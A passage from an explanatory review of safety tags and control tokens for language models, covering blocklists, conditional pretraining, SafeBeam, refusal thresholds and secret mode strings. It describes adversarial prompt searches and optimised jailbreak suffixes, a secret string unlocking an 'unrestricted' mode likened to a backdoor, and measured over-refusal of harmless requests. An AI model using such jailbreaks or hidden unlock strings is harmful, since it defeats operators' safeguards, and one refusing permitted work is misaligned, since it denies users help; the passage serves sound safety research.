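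Paech and colleagues leave toxic text to future work, and their results for clichés may not carry over to it. A story rarely depends on the name "Elara", so an equally good replacement is easy to find. But an insult usually depends on the whole sentence, and going back to the start of "idiot" to choose another word leaves "Your brother is a thief and an" in place. A soft ban also allows the banned word when the context strongly calls for it. This is helpful for an essay on tapestry, but a person trying to provoke a chatbot will try to create such a context.

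### Playing Taboo

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word for others to guess, without using certain related words. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) used 194 cards from the Italian edition to compare a fixed mask with backtracking.

The fixed mask bans tokens before the model starts to write. To catch variants, the program reduces each forbidden word to its stem and bans every token that begins with the stem or forms the beginning of it. On one card the forbidden phrase was *per la miseria*, an exclamation that contains the ordinary Italian words for "for" and "the". The mask for that card removed 2,171 tokens, including one for *larghezza* ("width"), because it starts with *la*. On average, the mask removed 469 tokens per card. The backtracking version instead checks each word after the model finishes it and goes back only if the word matches a forbidden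 stem.

The researchers also tried simply listing the forbidden words in the prompt. The table gives the share of descriptions that broke no rule, including the rule against saying the answer itself.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-20b with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 34.0% | 24.7% | 34.0% |
| Words listed in the prompt | 91.2% | 72.2% | 97.4% |
| Fixed mask | 98.5% | 82.5% | 92.3% |
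| Backtracking | 96.4% | 82.0% | 87.1% |

The mask and backtracking both nearly eliminated the forbidden words, and most of the remaining failures came from models stating the answer itself. With reasoning, gpt-oss-20b stated the answer in 2.1% of descriptions when the prompt listed the forbidden words, 7.7% with the mask and 12.4% with backtracking. The answer wasn't on the blocklist, so a model that can't use the obvious related words may use it instead. Banning one offensive word could similarly lead a chatbot to use a worse one.

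The mask banned many words needlessly, but this did surprisingly little harm. When Gemma 3 4B had to guess the answers from its own descriptions, the right word was among its ten most probable guesses 17.5% of the time with the mask and 17.0% with backtracking. Human players guessed 38.1% of the answers from descriptions written under a block, and 23.4% when the prompt had listed the forbidden words. These percentages are consistent with 24 of 63 descriptions and 15 of 64, so the gap is about 1.8 standard errors and could be chance. Blocking also made about 6% of the descriptions drift into another language, and led one to describe semolina as a small, often salty drop of liquid, like a tear.

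Listing banned words in the prompt works well with some models, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid them. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied such failures with 2,500 prompts that each called for a single word. An instruction not to use that word lowered its probability substantially in cases where models obeyed, but much less or not at all where they disobeyed.

A model that follows a list of banned words may still write in the style the list was meant to prevent. *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) examined a companion chatbot whose prompt forbade poetic language and named particular words. The chatbot used the named words 9 to 15 times less often than it did without that prompt. But it still used other sensory words about twice as often as the people it talked to did.

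### Filtering by where a reply is heading

The word scan could be replaced with an estimate of whether the finished reply will be safe. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) train a small network to estimate *V* from a model's activations, where *V* is the probability that the finished reply will be safe given what the model has written so far. The program draws a token from the model and accepts it if adding it would give a *V* of at least *c*, a set threshold. Otherwise it draws again. If every candidate in a batch fails, it takes the one with the highest *V*.

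*V* is close to what token-by-token blocking lacks. In the borrowed-tools example, every reply that starts with "Your" ends in an insult, so *V* is zero after that word and the filter rejects it immediately. The model then writes one of the two harmless replies. Maini and colleagues' SafeBeam also evaluates partial replies, but it uses the model's own prediction of a harmfulness tag.

Any filter will sometimes interfere with a reply that would have been safe anyway. Einbinder and colleagues prove a limit on how often this happens. If *V* is exact, and *p* is the probability that the unfiltered model answers a prompt safely, then:

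share of safe replies disturbed ≤ *c* / (1 − *c*) × average of (1 − *p*) / *p*

If *p* is 0.9 for every prompt and *c* is 0.3, the limit is 0.43 × 0.11, or just under 5%. It is this low because a reply that starts with a 90% chance of being safe seldom drops to 30% and still turns out safe. If *p* is only 0.5, the limit rises to 43%, so it is much less useful for prompts that often lead to unsafe replies. A real network's estimates contain errors, so the researchers set the threshold by testing it on a separate collection of safe replies.

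On three sets of safety prompts, the filter raised the share of harmless replies from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5%, and from 86% to 92.5%. A method that reweights tokens by *V* without a cut-off reached 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5%. Each figure has a standard error of about two points, so the two methods clearly differ only on the second set. The same language model labelled the network's training data and judged the final replies, which may have inflated the scores of both methods. Like a safe tag, the filter also inherits any errors in its labels.

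### Choosing between a list and a tag

A blocklist is better than a tag when the exact string matters. With Xu and colleagues' safe tag, 1.5% of replies to Reddit openings still contained a listed word, compared with none with the blocklists. An operator can read a list, see why the program blocked a reply, and add a new slur the same day, whereas a new tag needs labels and training. A list suits a company that must keep a particular slur or a private phone number out of its chatbot's replies, if the program checks the finished text and covers variants of the string.

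A tag works better than blocking words when the problem is a reply's meaning, because the labelling classifier scored whole replies. The best evidence is the two tests on gendered words, in which the tag reduced offensive replies far more than banning the words did. But Gehman and colleagues' nontoxic tag did slightly worse than their word filter, so a tag has this advantage only if its labels are informative.

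The two methods can also work together. With the "calm" tag, 2.0% of replies to Reddit openings still contained listed words. A blocklist would remove those words with little loss of speed. Xu and colleagues had both tools but didn't report testing them together. Such a test should have people read the affected replies, because a sentence may still be insulting without its swear word.

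## Tagging good and harmful text during pretraining

Gehman and colleagues gave GPT-2 a nontoxic tag after its pretraining, and the tag changed its output very little. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained a model the size of GPT-2 with tags from the first step. Its average toxicity score was about one-thirteenth that of a model trained on the same text without tags.

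### A tag on every sentence

The researchers took 1.95 million documents, or 3.32 billion tokens, from the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. They split the documents into sentences and estimated the probability that each was toxic using Detoxify, the classifier that Gao and colleagues later used to test web addresses as tags. Sentences that scored 0.00056 or less got a "good" tag in front of them, and the rest got a "bad" tag.

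The threshold is so strict that a sentence with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being toxic got the bad tag, so many harmless sentences presumably did too. A sentence got the good tag only if Detoxify gave it almost no chance of being toxic.

The model, which had 124 million parameters, learned to predict the tags as well as the text. With *x*ᵢ for a sentence and *c*ᵢ for its tag, training maximised:

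log p(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ)

Here the model predicts the tags as well as the text, whereas in Keskar and colleagues' formula the tag is only a condition. At the end of each sentence, the model therefore estimates how likely the next one is to be bad. *How to Control an LLM’s Behavior (why my P(DOOM) went down)*, a forum post about the paper, suggests monitoring this probability for signs of a jailbreak. The probability should rise when a jailbreak starts to work, even if the decoding program never lets the model write the bad tag.

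To generate text, the program starts with the good tag and then sets the probability of both tags to zero, which probably weakens the method after the first sentence. During training, the researchers left the tag off 1% of sentences, which slightly improved the model's predictions of ordinary untagged text. Because these sentences were chosen at random, they were as likely to be toxic as any others in the same context. A model that had learned the training data perfectly would therefore write its second sentence with no direct influence from the tag, although a clean first sentence makes a clean second one more likely. Putting the good tag before every sentence would avoid this problem. In a separate experiment on Python code, Korbak and colleagues blocked only the bad tag and let the model write the good tag before each line.

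### What the tag changed

Each model wrote 4,096 short texts from scratch. The average Detoxify score was 0.0141 for the ordinarily trained model and 92% lower, at 0.0011, for the tagged model. Measures of the most toxic texts were lower by a similar factor, so the reduction wasn't limited to mild text. The tagged model's score was still falling at the end of training.

Detoxify both labelled the training text and scored the results, so the tagged model may have learned some of Detoxify's quirks. The comparison doesn't include human judges. Even Detoxify's average score of 0.0011 is about twice the threshold for a good sentence, so some of the texts would have got the bad tag if it had scored them as single sentences.

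The tag made the model's text somewhat less varied. Korbak and colleagues measured the entropy of the words across 2,048 samples, which is higher when a model spreads its choices over more words. Entropy was lower with the tag than with ordinary training, though far from a collapse, and the tagged model didn't repeat itself much more within a text. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) describes the aim of conditional training with the same identity from Bayes' rule as before. Some loss of variety is to be expected, because with a strict threshold the good tag rules out much of what the model could have written.

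### Tagging compared with filtering

Korbak and colleagues compared tagging with filtering, in which they dropped documents whose average toxicity was too high and repeated the rest until the model had trained on the same number of tokens. They also tried "unlikelihood" training, which lowers the probability of the tokens in bad sentences, and two methods that give better sentences more weight.

To check whether each method damaged the model in other ways, the researchers measured how much the model's predictions differed from those of GPT-3, a much larger model, on text GPT-3 had written. Tagging gave the lowest toxicity of all these methods and stayed closest to GPT-3. The tagged model was also slightly better than the ordinary one at predicting the last word of a passage, while the other methods lowered accuracy on this test.

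Filtering ranked first or second on all three of the paper's tasks, which also included avoiding personal information and following style rules for Python code. It beat tagging on the Python task, but on both the Python and personal information tasks it harmed the model's general predictions more than any other method tested.

The comparison favours tagging in one respect, because the tags applied to single sentences while the filter removed whole documents, including clean sentences near toxic ones. Korbak and colleagues found that tags worked much better on sentences than on documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, later found the same for filters. Using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, they showed that filtering single tokens removed as much of it as filtering documents, with less harm to other abilities. Token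 filtering became more effective as models grew. For their largest models, it slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have.

But a filter that removes knowledge won't necessarily remove rudeness, because a model can still form an insult from ordinary words, even though it can't easily work out medical facts it has never read.

Tagging also requires running a classifier over the training data, which is a large job at the scale of a modern model. Google added control tokens for toxicity to only a fraction of the pretraining data for PaLM 2 (2023). Korbak and colleagues describe the model's results on toxicity as good, and Google says it has "built-in control over toxic generation". If tagging a fraction is enough, developers can skip most of the labelling, and the model also gets plenty of training on text without tags.

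### Ten rounds of hostile prompts

Korbak and colleagues also used another language model, InstructGPT, to search for prompts that would make their models write toxic text. They began with prompts from RealToxicityPrompts known to be difficult. In each round, they picked four prompts, favouring those that had drawn the most toxic replies, and asked InstructGPT for 20 more like them. The target model then wrote 512 replies to each new prompt. They ran ten rounds and repeated the whole search ten times for each model.

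The tagged model remained much less toxic than the ordinary one, by up to a factor of ten. The ordinary model's replies to its worst prompt had an average toxicity score of 0.96, while the tagged model's replies to its worst prompt, "You're so stupid, you", averaged 0.16.

However, an average of 0.16 is about 145 times the tagged model's average when it wrote from scratch. The scores also kept rising from round to round without clearly leveling off by the tenth, so a longer search would probably have found higher-scoring prompts. The program put the good tag in front of the hostile prompt, but almost no training sentence combined a good tag with an opening like "You're so stupid, you", so the model had few examples of how to continue when the tag and the words conflicted.

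Unlikelihood training was much more robust to these prompts than tagging. But it had very low accuracy on the last-word test and was the least robust method on the personal information task.

### A warning inside harmful text

Korbak and colleagues put their tag before the sentence it labels. Maini and colleagues instead insert their warning marker throughout harmful text, at 5% of token positions, and never in safe text. They also tried rates of 3% and 10%, but 5% gave the lowest attack success rate.

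At each step, their decoder, SafeBeam (Safe Beam Search), discards the half of the candidate replies that the marker is most likely to follow. It then keeps the remaining candidates whose text is most probable.

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's locked shed. The program is keeping two partial replies, "You could" with a probability of 0.30 and "It's best" with a probability of 0.10. It extends each with three words. The numbers are invented.

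| Candidate | Probability of the text | Probability of the marker next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You could break" | 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.150 | 4.5% | Discarded as risky |
| "You could force" | 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.090 | 4.2% | Discarded as risky |
| "It's best to" | 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.080 | 0.4% | Kept |
| "You could ask" | 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.030 | 0.3% | Kept |
| "It's best not" | 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010 | 0.1% | Too improbable |
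| "It's best done" | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 | 2.0% | Discarded as risky |

Ordinary beam search would have kept "You could break" and "You could force". SafeBeam continues with "It's best to" and "You could ask".

The rule compares candidates only with each other, so SafeBeam would discard three of the six over tiny differences in the marker's probability even if all were harmless, and would pass three to the next stage even if all were harmful. The method also needs more computation, since the model has to process all six candidates to get the marker probabilities, while ordinary beam search processes only the two it keeps.

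### Attack success after harmless fine-tuning

The marker was one part of a larger programme. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite web text that scored 1 to 3 on their 0-to-5 harm scale so that it explained the dangers. In one example, a web page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains this history to a child. From text that scored 4 or 5, they made dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and says why. They then turned these dialogues into articles that teach the same moral lesson.

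They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures of this data, followed by instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on requests and answers. This stage included examples of refusals, and afterwards nearly all harmful requests failed on every model. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems. Such training often makes models less likely to refuse harmful requests, even though the problems themselves are harmless. The table gives the attack success rate after the mathematics fine-tuning.

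| Training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Score-0 text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with the warning marker | about 8% |
| Ordinary pretraining, marker only in instruction tuning | about 30% |

Training on only the safest text gave the worst result. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the model never seeing harmful text and so not learning how to respond to it. Xu and colleagues' filtered chatbot may have had a similar problem. But Rathi and Radford report that their models could still learn appropriate behaviour in the area filtered out of their training data.

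Developers still filter pretraining data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data before pretraining. The model's developers then trained a separate copy for safety and used it as one of two teachers for the final version.

### How much the marker adds

The marker seems to lower the rate from 20.0% to about 8%, but part of this drop may come from the SafeBeam decoder. An operator can't set the marker to a safe value, so its most direct use is in SafeBeam. Maini and colleagues found that their safety-trained models beat the ordinary model with or without SafeBeam. The rewritten text and refusals could explain that result even if the marker had no effect.

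In theory, the marker could also help with ordinary decoding, because its absence suggests that text is safe. If each position in harmful text has a 5% chance of holding a marker, a harmful passage of 50 tokens has only an 8% chance of containing none (0.95⁵⁰). Text the classifier judged safe never contains one, so a 50-token passage is about 13 times as likely to have no markers if it comes from safe text. A user's harmful request contains no markers either, which should make the model more likely to respond as in the safe text where such requests appear, such as the refusal dialogues. Nobody seems to have tested whether models use the absence of markers this way.

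The comparison between 8% and 30% also overstates the advantage of adding the marker during pretraining. Maini and colleagues use it to argue that the marker must be added then, because adding it later is "brittle". But the model with the late marker had ordinary pretraining, apparently without the rewritten text, refusals and moral education, so it should be compared with the 38.8% for unaltered web text. On that basis, the late marker removed about 23% of successful attacks. The early marker, together with any contribution from SafeBeam, removed about 60% of the attacks that still succeeded after the other measures.

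These measures did little harm to the models in other respects. Training on unaltered web text gave an average score of 42.8% on nine standard tests, and training with the rewritten text, refusals and moral education gave 42.9%. The safety-trained models were also at least as willing to answer harmless questions that sound harmful.

### When to begin

Sam and colleagues kept the same data and safety measures but varied when the measures began. Their models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. One model trained with the measures from the start. Others trained on safe text alone until the measures began after 20% or 60% of the tokens, and the last trained only on safe text.

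The best time to introduce the measures, including the marker, depended on the decoder. With SafeBeam, models were safest when the measures were in place from the start of pretraining. With ordinary sampling, starting after 20% or 60% of pretraining gave the safest models before the mathematics fine-tuning, and starting after about 20% gave the safest models after it. Training on safe text alone again produced the least safe base model.

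The SafeBeam result makes sense because SafeBeam relies on the model's estimate of the marker's probability, and an earlier start gives the model more practice at estimating it. Sam and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell safe from harmful text using the model's internal activations. The classifier worked best when the marker had been present from the start, and starting early helped less without the marker. These classifier results are the clearest evidence that the marker itself changes what a model learns.

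The researchers also tested an attack with optimised text. They used a program to search for strings of characters that made the model comply when added to a harmful request. Against this attack, the strongest in the study, SafeBeam worked much better with a start at 20% or 60% than with a start at 0%, even though an early start had helped it with plain requests.

The paper offers only guesses about why a delay might help. An earlier start also means more training on the safety data, so timing and quantity change together. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data didn't consistently give safer models, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own. However, they seem to have pretrained only one model for each start time, so differences between training runs could also produce this uneven pattern.

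In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) separated timing from quantity more carefully. They gave about 10% of their pretraining documents short first-person reflections in which an assistant comments on the text in light of a written list of values. A special assistant token comes before each reflection and, after training, before each of the assistant's answers, so it works as a control token for a speaker. One model with three billion parameters had the reflections throughout its 500 billion tokens of training, while another had the same reflections only in the final stage.

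The model with late reflections resisted jailbreaks at least as well as the one with early reflections, and both did better than a model trained on filtered text. But only the early reflections changed the models' choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data. The model with early reflections chose the risky option 19 percentage points less often than the one with late reflections. In a smaller pair of models, the gap was about 4 points.

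This suggests that the right time to start depends on the goal. A developer who mainly wants a model to refuse harmful requests may be able to wait until late in pretraining, which is cheaper and makes later changes easier.

### Rewriting without a tag

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) use no tags in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*. Their method, first released in January 2026 as Self-Improving Pretraining, splits documents into pieces of 128 tokens. When a piece is unsafe, an already trained language model rewrites it but leaves the unsafe text before it unchanged. The new model is therefore trained to continue harmful text safely, which it couldn't learn from filtered data.

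Another finished model acts as a judge. Depending on the version of the method, it compares the original piece, the rewritten piece or the new model's own attempts, and the new model learns from the winner. The new model's attempts are poor early in training and seldom win, but they win more often as it improves.

The researchers trained models with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch and scored the safety of their text out of 100. They also compared the models' text quality with that of Llama 2, an existing model of the same size.

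| Training | Safety | Share of quality comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 85.2 | 1.3% |
| Rewritten text, no judge | 96.7 | 1.6% |
| Judge chooses between rewritten text and the model's own | 97.5 | 32.4% |

Rewriting accounts for nearly all of the safety gain, and the judge mainly improves quality. When the researchers instead continued training Llama 2, the full method raised its safety score from 76.9 to 91.1.

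A model with a high safety score isn't always useful. Tan and colleagues trained one version on its own text without a judge, and it ended up writing meaningless but safe strings of words and symbols. Meaningless output may also explain why the model trained from scratch on the original text scored higher for safety than the much more fluent Llama 2. Conditional training is less exposed to this problem because the tag only selects among text people have written.

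A model trained with good and bad tags can still produce the bad text, and anyone who controls the tag can ask for it. Rewriting the harmful text leaves no such tag to misuse, but it also leaves no tag for an operator who needs harmful text for a legitimate purpose, such as building a dataset to train a classifier.

### Why a binary tag worked better than in 2020

Korbak and colleagues' tag had only two values, like the safe and unsafe tags that Xu and colleagues tested in 2020. Yet it cut average toxicity by 92%, while the safe tag on Xu and colleagues' larger chatbot cut the flag rate by only 20%. The studies used different measures, so these figures can't be compared exactly, but the gap is large enough to matter.

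The stage of training explains some of the difference, since the safe tag also worked much better in Xu and colleagues' smaller chatbot, which learned it from the start. Korbak and colleagues tested the effect of stage directly by adding tags to models that had already completed half or nine-tenths of their training without them. On the personal information task, where lower scores are better, the score was 0.0013 with tags throughout, 0.0018 with tags for the second half, and 0.0023 with tags for only the last tenth. When tags were added late, the model also got worse for the first 100 million tokens while it adjusted. A small fine-tuning dataset might run out before the model recovered.

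Even so, training that introduced the tags late also used less tagged text. Korbak and colleagues link the benefit to the amount of feedback, and their experiment can't show how much timing alone matters.

The methods also differ in how often tags appear. Korbak and colleagues tagged each sentence, and their documents averaged about 1,700 tokens, so at 25 tokens per sentence, each document carried nearly 70 tags. The nontoxic tag on GPT-2 appeared once per document, and a model soon learns more about a document's tone from the text than from a label at the top. Xu and colleagues tagged every reply, which was often enough, but the larger chatbot's training data lacked unsafe replies to contrast with the safe ones.

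The strict threshold helped provide that contrast. If it divided the sentences equally between good and bad, each tag would carry one bit of information, or 0.04 bits per token in a 25-token sentence. If only 2% of documents are toxic, as in the GPT-2 experiment, a pair of tags carries an average of 0.14 bits per document. In a 1,000-token document, that is nearly 300 times less information per token, so a model gains almost nothing by learning to use the tag.

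A strict threshold also means that doubtful sentences get the bad tag. Fewer toxic sentences should then get the good tag by mistake, an error that limits how well a safe tag works.

The tests also differed. Korbak and colleagues' main result comes from text generated without a prompt, so no earlier text could work against the tag, while Xu and colleagues' chatbots had to answer Reddit users. But the nontoxic tag on GPT-2 was weak even without a prompt, so an easier test can't fully explain the difference in results. Training stage, tag density and threshold all differed between these studies. An experiment that changed one at a time would be feasible at 124 million parameters and would show which one developers most need to get right.

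### Keeping the tag apart from the text

Better training doesn't stop a hostile prompt from working against a tag. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, trace the problem to the way an ordinary model works out what kind of text it is reading. With *f* for the kind of text, its prediction is an average over the possibilities:

p(next token | context) = sum over f of p(next token | context, f) × p(f | context)

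Suppose the next word is an insult 10% of the time on Reddit and 0.1% of the time on Wikipedia. If the model assigns a 10% probability that the text is from Reddit, the probability of an insult is about 1.1%. A user who adds a few lines of Reddit-like chat might raise the model's estimate to 90%, and the probability of an insult to about 9%. Whoever writes the context controls that estimate. A tag is meant to fix it in advance, but when the tag is just another token in the context, later text can still outweigh it.

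Castillo and colleagues therefore gave their model, Mancelle-3B, a separate input for tags. One network reads the tags, and a second writes the text using the first network's output, which the text can't change. The model gets a new set of tags for each segment of about 256 tokens. During training, the researchers spliced the text to make it harder to predict from what came before, which made the tags more useful.

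The forum post noted that adding a tag normally means repeating part of pretraining, so a developer has to guess in advance which properties will matter. Castillo and colleagues tried to avoid this by using 844 tags for a wide range of topics and traits, instead of just good and bad. They found the tags automatically by grouping patterns in another language model's activations. An operator can ask for a property, ask for its absence, or leave it unspecified.

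Mancelle-3B followed its tags more strongly than comparable open models followed prompts or changes to their activations, and it kept following them under hostile prompts that made those other methods fail. It was about as easy to steer as Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a widely used model of similar size, and much more resistant to hostile prompts, though it was trained on less than 5% as much text. A 400-million-parameter version with the separate input also gave stronger and more robust control than an ordinary model of the same size trained with the same recipe, which suggests that the design itself helps, not just the choice of training data.

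Separating the tags doesn't completely remove the influence of the context, because the first factor in the formula, p(next token | context, f), still depends on the earlier text. An insult can therefore remain likely after enough abusive text, even when *f* is fixed. Translating a request into the right mixture of 844 tags is also hard. The researchers trained a small add-on to produce the mixture from a one-sentence description. On new concepts, its mixture had a similarity of 0.41 to one fitted to labelled examples, where 1 is a perfect match. Picking the tags whose descriptions best matched the sentence gave 0.03.

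## Safety tags in instruction-tuned assistants

Most people now use language models as assistants, which developers have fine-tuned to follow requests. An assistant can fail by refusing a harmless request or by helping with a harmful one. Since 2024, researchers have built several kinds of safety tag to control whether an assistant helps or refuses.

### A threshold for refusing

Jain and colleagues trained refusal and response markers that let an operator use a threshold to control whether the model refuses a request. They fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on ordinary conversations mixed with about 10,000 refusals and 1,000 answers to borderline requests. The refusals covered five categories, including unsafe requests, questions with missing details, and requests for the model's personal opinions.

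The table shows the effect of two thresholds on three requests, using invented probabilities.

| Request | Probability of the refusal marker | Threshold 0.1 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "How do I close a frozen program?" | 0.02 | Answers | Answers |
| "How do I open a locked door without a key?" | 0.30 | Refuses | Answers |
| "How do I break into my neighbour's flat?" | 0.95 | Refuses | Refuses |

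Only the request about the locked door depends on the threshold. If the marker's probability were an accurate estimate of the chance that refusing is right, an operator could calculate the best threshold from the cost of each kind of mistake:

threshold = cost of a wrong refusal / (cost of a wrong refusal + cost of a wrong answer)

If the marker's probabilities were accurate, a threshold of 0.1 would suit an operator who considers a wrong answer nine times as bad as a wrong refusal. The real probabilities are too rough for this. Jain and colleagues found an average gap of 0.12 between the marker's predicted probability and how often the model produced it. The gap was 0.27 when they compared predicted refusals with actual ones.

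With a threshold of 0.1, the model refused all the unsafe requests in the test, but it had already refused 99.5% under ordinary sampling. Wrong refusals of borderline requests rose from 13.3% to 22.8%. Separate markers for the five categories gave finer control. Lowering the threshold for the two categories with the lowest refusal rates raised correct refusals from about 85% to 90% in one and 94% in the other, while wrong refusals of borderline requests rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%.

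The marker doesn't fully determine the answer. Of 323 answers that began with the response marker, 46 were still refusals. The researchers also switched off the refusal marker and tested the model on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe requests and 250 harmless ones that sound unsafe. The model still refused 63.5% of the unsafe requests, down from 90.5%. This limits an operator's control, but it also means the model can still refuse unsafe requests when a user gets around the marker. Jain and colleagues warn that users might try to insert the response marker themselves, so a service has to prevent them from doing so.

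### What borderline examples add

The 1,000 borderline examples were requests that the model should answer even though they resemble ones it should refuse. These examples prevented more wrong refusals than the marker did.

| Training data | Marker | F1 score for refusing | Borderline requests wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | No | 90.0 | 31.8% |
| Refusals only | Yes | 91.4 | 32.9% |
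| Refusals and borderline examples | No | 91.8 | 18.2% |
| Refusals and borderline examples | Yes | 94.0 | 13.3% |

On a test of 379 borderline requests, the marker lowered wrong refusals from 18.2% to 13.3%, a difference of about 1.9 standard errors. The effect also varied between models. With the newer Llama 3.1, wrong refusals fell from 19.1% to 11.4%, but with Mistral they rose from 12.1% to 14.5%.

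In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to refuse questions about events too recent for it to know. After training on 2,000 such refusals, it also refused about 15% of ordinary trivia questions. Adding an equal number of answerable questions about dated events prevented the unwanted refusals. The earlier chatbots needed text with and without a trait to learn its tag, and an assistant seems to also need examples close to the boundary between what it should refuse and what it should answer.

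### Secret strings

A refusal marker separates refusing from complying, but a model can also respond to a harmful request constructively, by explaining the risks or suggesting something legal. In *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, Si, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one model to give constructive, refusing or unrestricted answers. They intended the unrestricted mode for a company's own safety testing.

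The researchers had Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, write all three kinds of answer to each of about 11,000 English requests. They then fine-tuned it on these answers, with a different random string for each kind in the system prompt, which is text that the operator places before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. At generation time, the operator's server inserts the string for the desired mode. Because the strings have no meaning of their own, the model can learn what each one stands for only from the answers paired with it.

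The researchers' classifier gave each answer 0 points if it was unsafe, 1 if it was a refusal and 2 if it was safe and constructive. The researchers then rescaled the average to a range of 0 to 100, so a model that refused everything would score 50.

| Training | Average score on five English tests |
|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 78.3 |
| Constructive answers, written on their own | 77.6 |
| Constructive answers, written alongside the other two kinds | 93.0 |
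| The same, followed by training on preferences between the three kinds | 97.6 |
| All three kinds with strings, constructive mode | 97.6 |

Most of the gain came from better training answers. Asking the model for three contrasting answers at once produced better constructive answers, and fine-tuning on only the constructive ones, without any tag, raised the score by 15 points. Adding the strings and the other two kinds of answer raised it by about 4.5 more and matched a procedure that needed a second stage of training.

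In constructive mode, 95.8% of answers were constructive, and in refusing mode, 88.6% were refusals. The unrestricted mode was less consistent. The refusing mode also refused 84% of all XSTest requests. Only 200 of the 450 requests are unsafe, so it must have refused at least 70% of the harmless ones. This over-refusal matters less if the operator uses the mode only after a separate moderation system has flagged a request, as Si and colleagues suggest.

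The same method can select between sets of rules. The researchers trained another version on both American and Chinese safety policies, with an extra tag for each, and it scored 97.5 on the English tests and 95.1 on the Chinese ones.

### If a string leaks

Someone who learned the string for the unrestricted mode and could put it in the system prompt would have a model trained to help with harmful requests. Guessing the string is impractical because the example strings have eight characters, apparently lower-case letters and digits, which allows about 2.8 trillion combinations. A wrong guess also leaves the model fairly safe. The version with two policies scored 90.8 on the English tests when given random strings and 94.0 with no system prompt, both well above the original model's score.

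A leak through a careless employee or a stolen configuration file is more likely. The operator could filter the string out of users' messages, but a user might find a way around the filter. Replacing the string is harder than changing a password, because the link between the string and the behaviour is in the model's weights and the operator would have to retrain the model. Si and colleagues don't seem to have tested whether a valid string works in a user's message, which would help show how serious a leak would be.

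Keeping a safety tag secret gives no protection once a company publishes the model's weights, because anyone who runs the model can write its system prompt and search for a string that works. The researchers therefore kept the model with the unrestricted mode private and released one without it.

The method works much like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Si and colleagues argue that theirs is different because the operator knows about the strings and uses them openly in a controlled setting. That difference depends on who knows the strings, so a leak would remove it. A company could avoid the problem by keeping a separate model for safety testing, but it would then have to maintain two models.

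### A safety bit inside the model

In *Safe Transformer*, Feng, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) put the control inside the model rather than in the text. They inserted a small module halfway through the layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with one billion parameters. The module produces a safety bit, 1 for "help" or 0 for "refuse", which the later layers receive along with the text.

In the first of two training stages, the module learned to classify 36,000 requests as safe or unsafe. In the second, the later layers learned to respond according to the bit. Each of 9,000 harmless requests appeared twice, once with the bit at 1 and a helpful answer, and once with the bit at 0 and a stock refusal such as "I cannot help with that." Because the request was the same both times, the model could predict which response followed only by using the bit. This solves a problem that weakened earlier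 safe tags, where the model could often infer most of the tag's information from the conversation.

At generation time, the operator can set the bit by hand or leave it to the module. The later layers learned to respond reliably to the bit. Setting it to 0 made the model refuse every XSTest request, including the harmless ones. Setting it to 1 made the model behave almost exactly like the original, which answered 94.8% of the harmless requests and refused 42.0% of the unsafe ones.

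The module was much worse at choosing the bit. In automatic mode, the model refused 99.5% of the unsafe requests but answered only about 32% of the harmless ones. It refused to explain how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a program. The classifier had separated safe and unsafe requests almost perfectly on its own test data, but the safe requests came from one dataset and the unsafe ones from another, so it may have learned to recognise the datasets, or words common in one of them. The training data also lacked the kind of borderline requests that helped Jain and colleagues' model.

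This excess of caution makes the attack results look better than they are, because a model that refused everything would score 0%. The attack success rate, averaged over three sets of harmful questions and four ways of asking them, fell from 24.1% for the original model to about 2.2%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 0–0.7%, but the rate was around 20% in one test that added a misleading suffix to the question. A version fine-tuned only on helpful answers did better on that test, at 5.8%. Feng and colleagues didn't compare the bit with ordinary refusal training, so it is unclear how much the module contributes.

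The module also made the model less capable. Accuracy fell from 36.1% to 24.0% on school mathematics problems and from 46.2% to 41.7% on a broad test of knowledge. The researchers blame the narrow training data for much of this and suggest that more varied data would help. They haven't tried the method on a larger model.

### Separate vectors for separate rules

A single safe setting is too coarse for an operator whose rules depend on the user. For example, an operator may allow questions about betting from adults but not from children. *MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives each rule its own tag and lets the operator combine the tags.

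Each tag consists of up to five learned vectors, which are lists of numbers in the format the model uses for tokens. Training adjusts only these vectors and leaves the model's weights unchanged. To apply a rule, the program places the rule's vectors before the user's request. Users can't type the vectors because they don't correspond to any word. Removing the vectors restores the original model exactly. A leaked tag would also do less harm than a leaked secret string, because each tag only adds a restriction.

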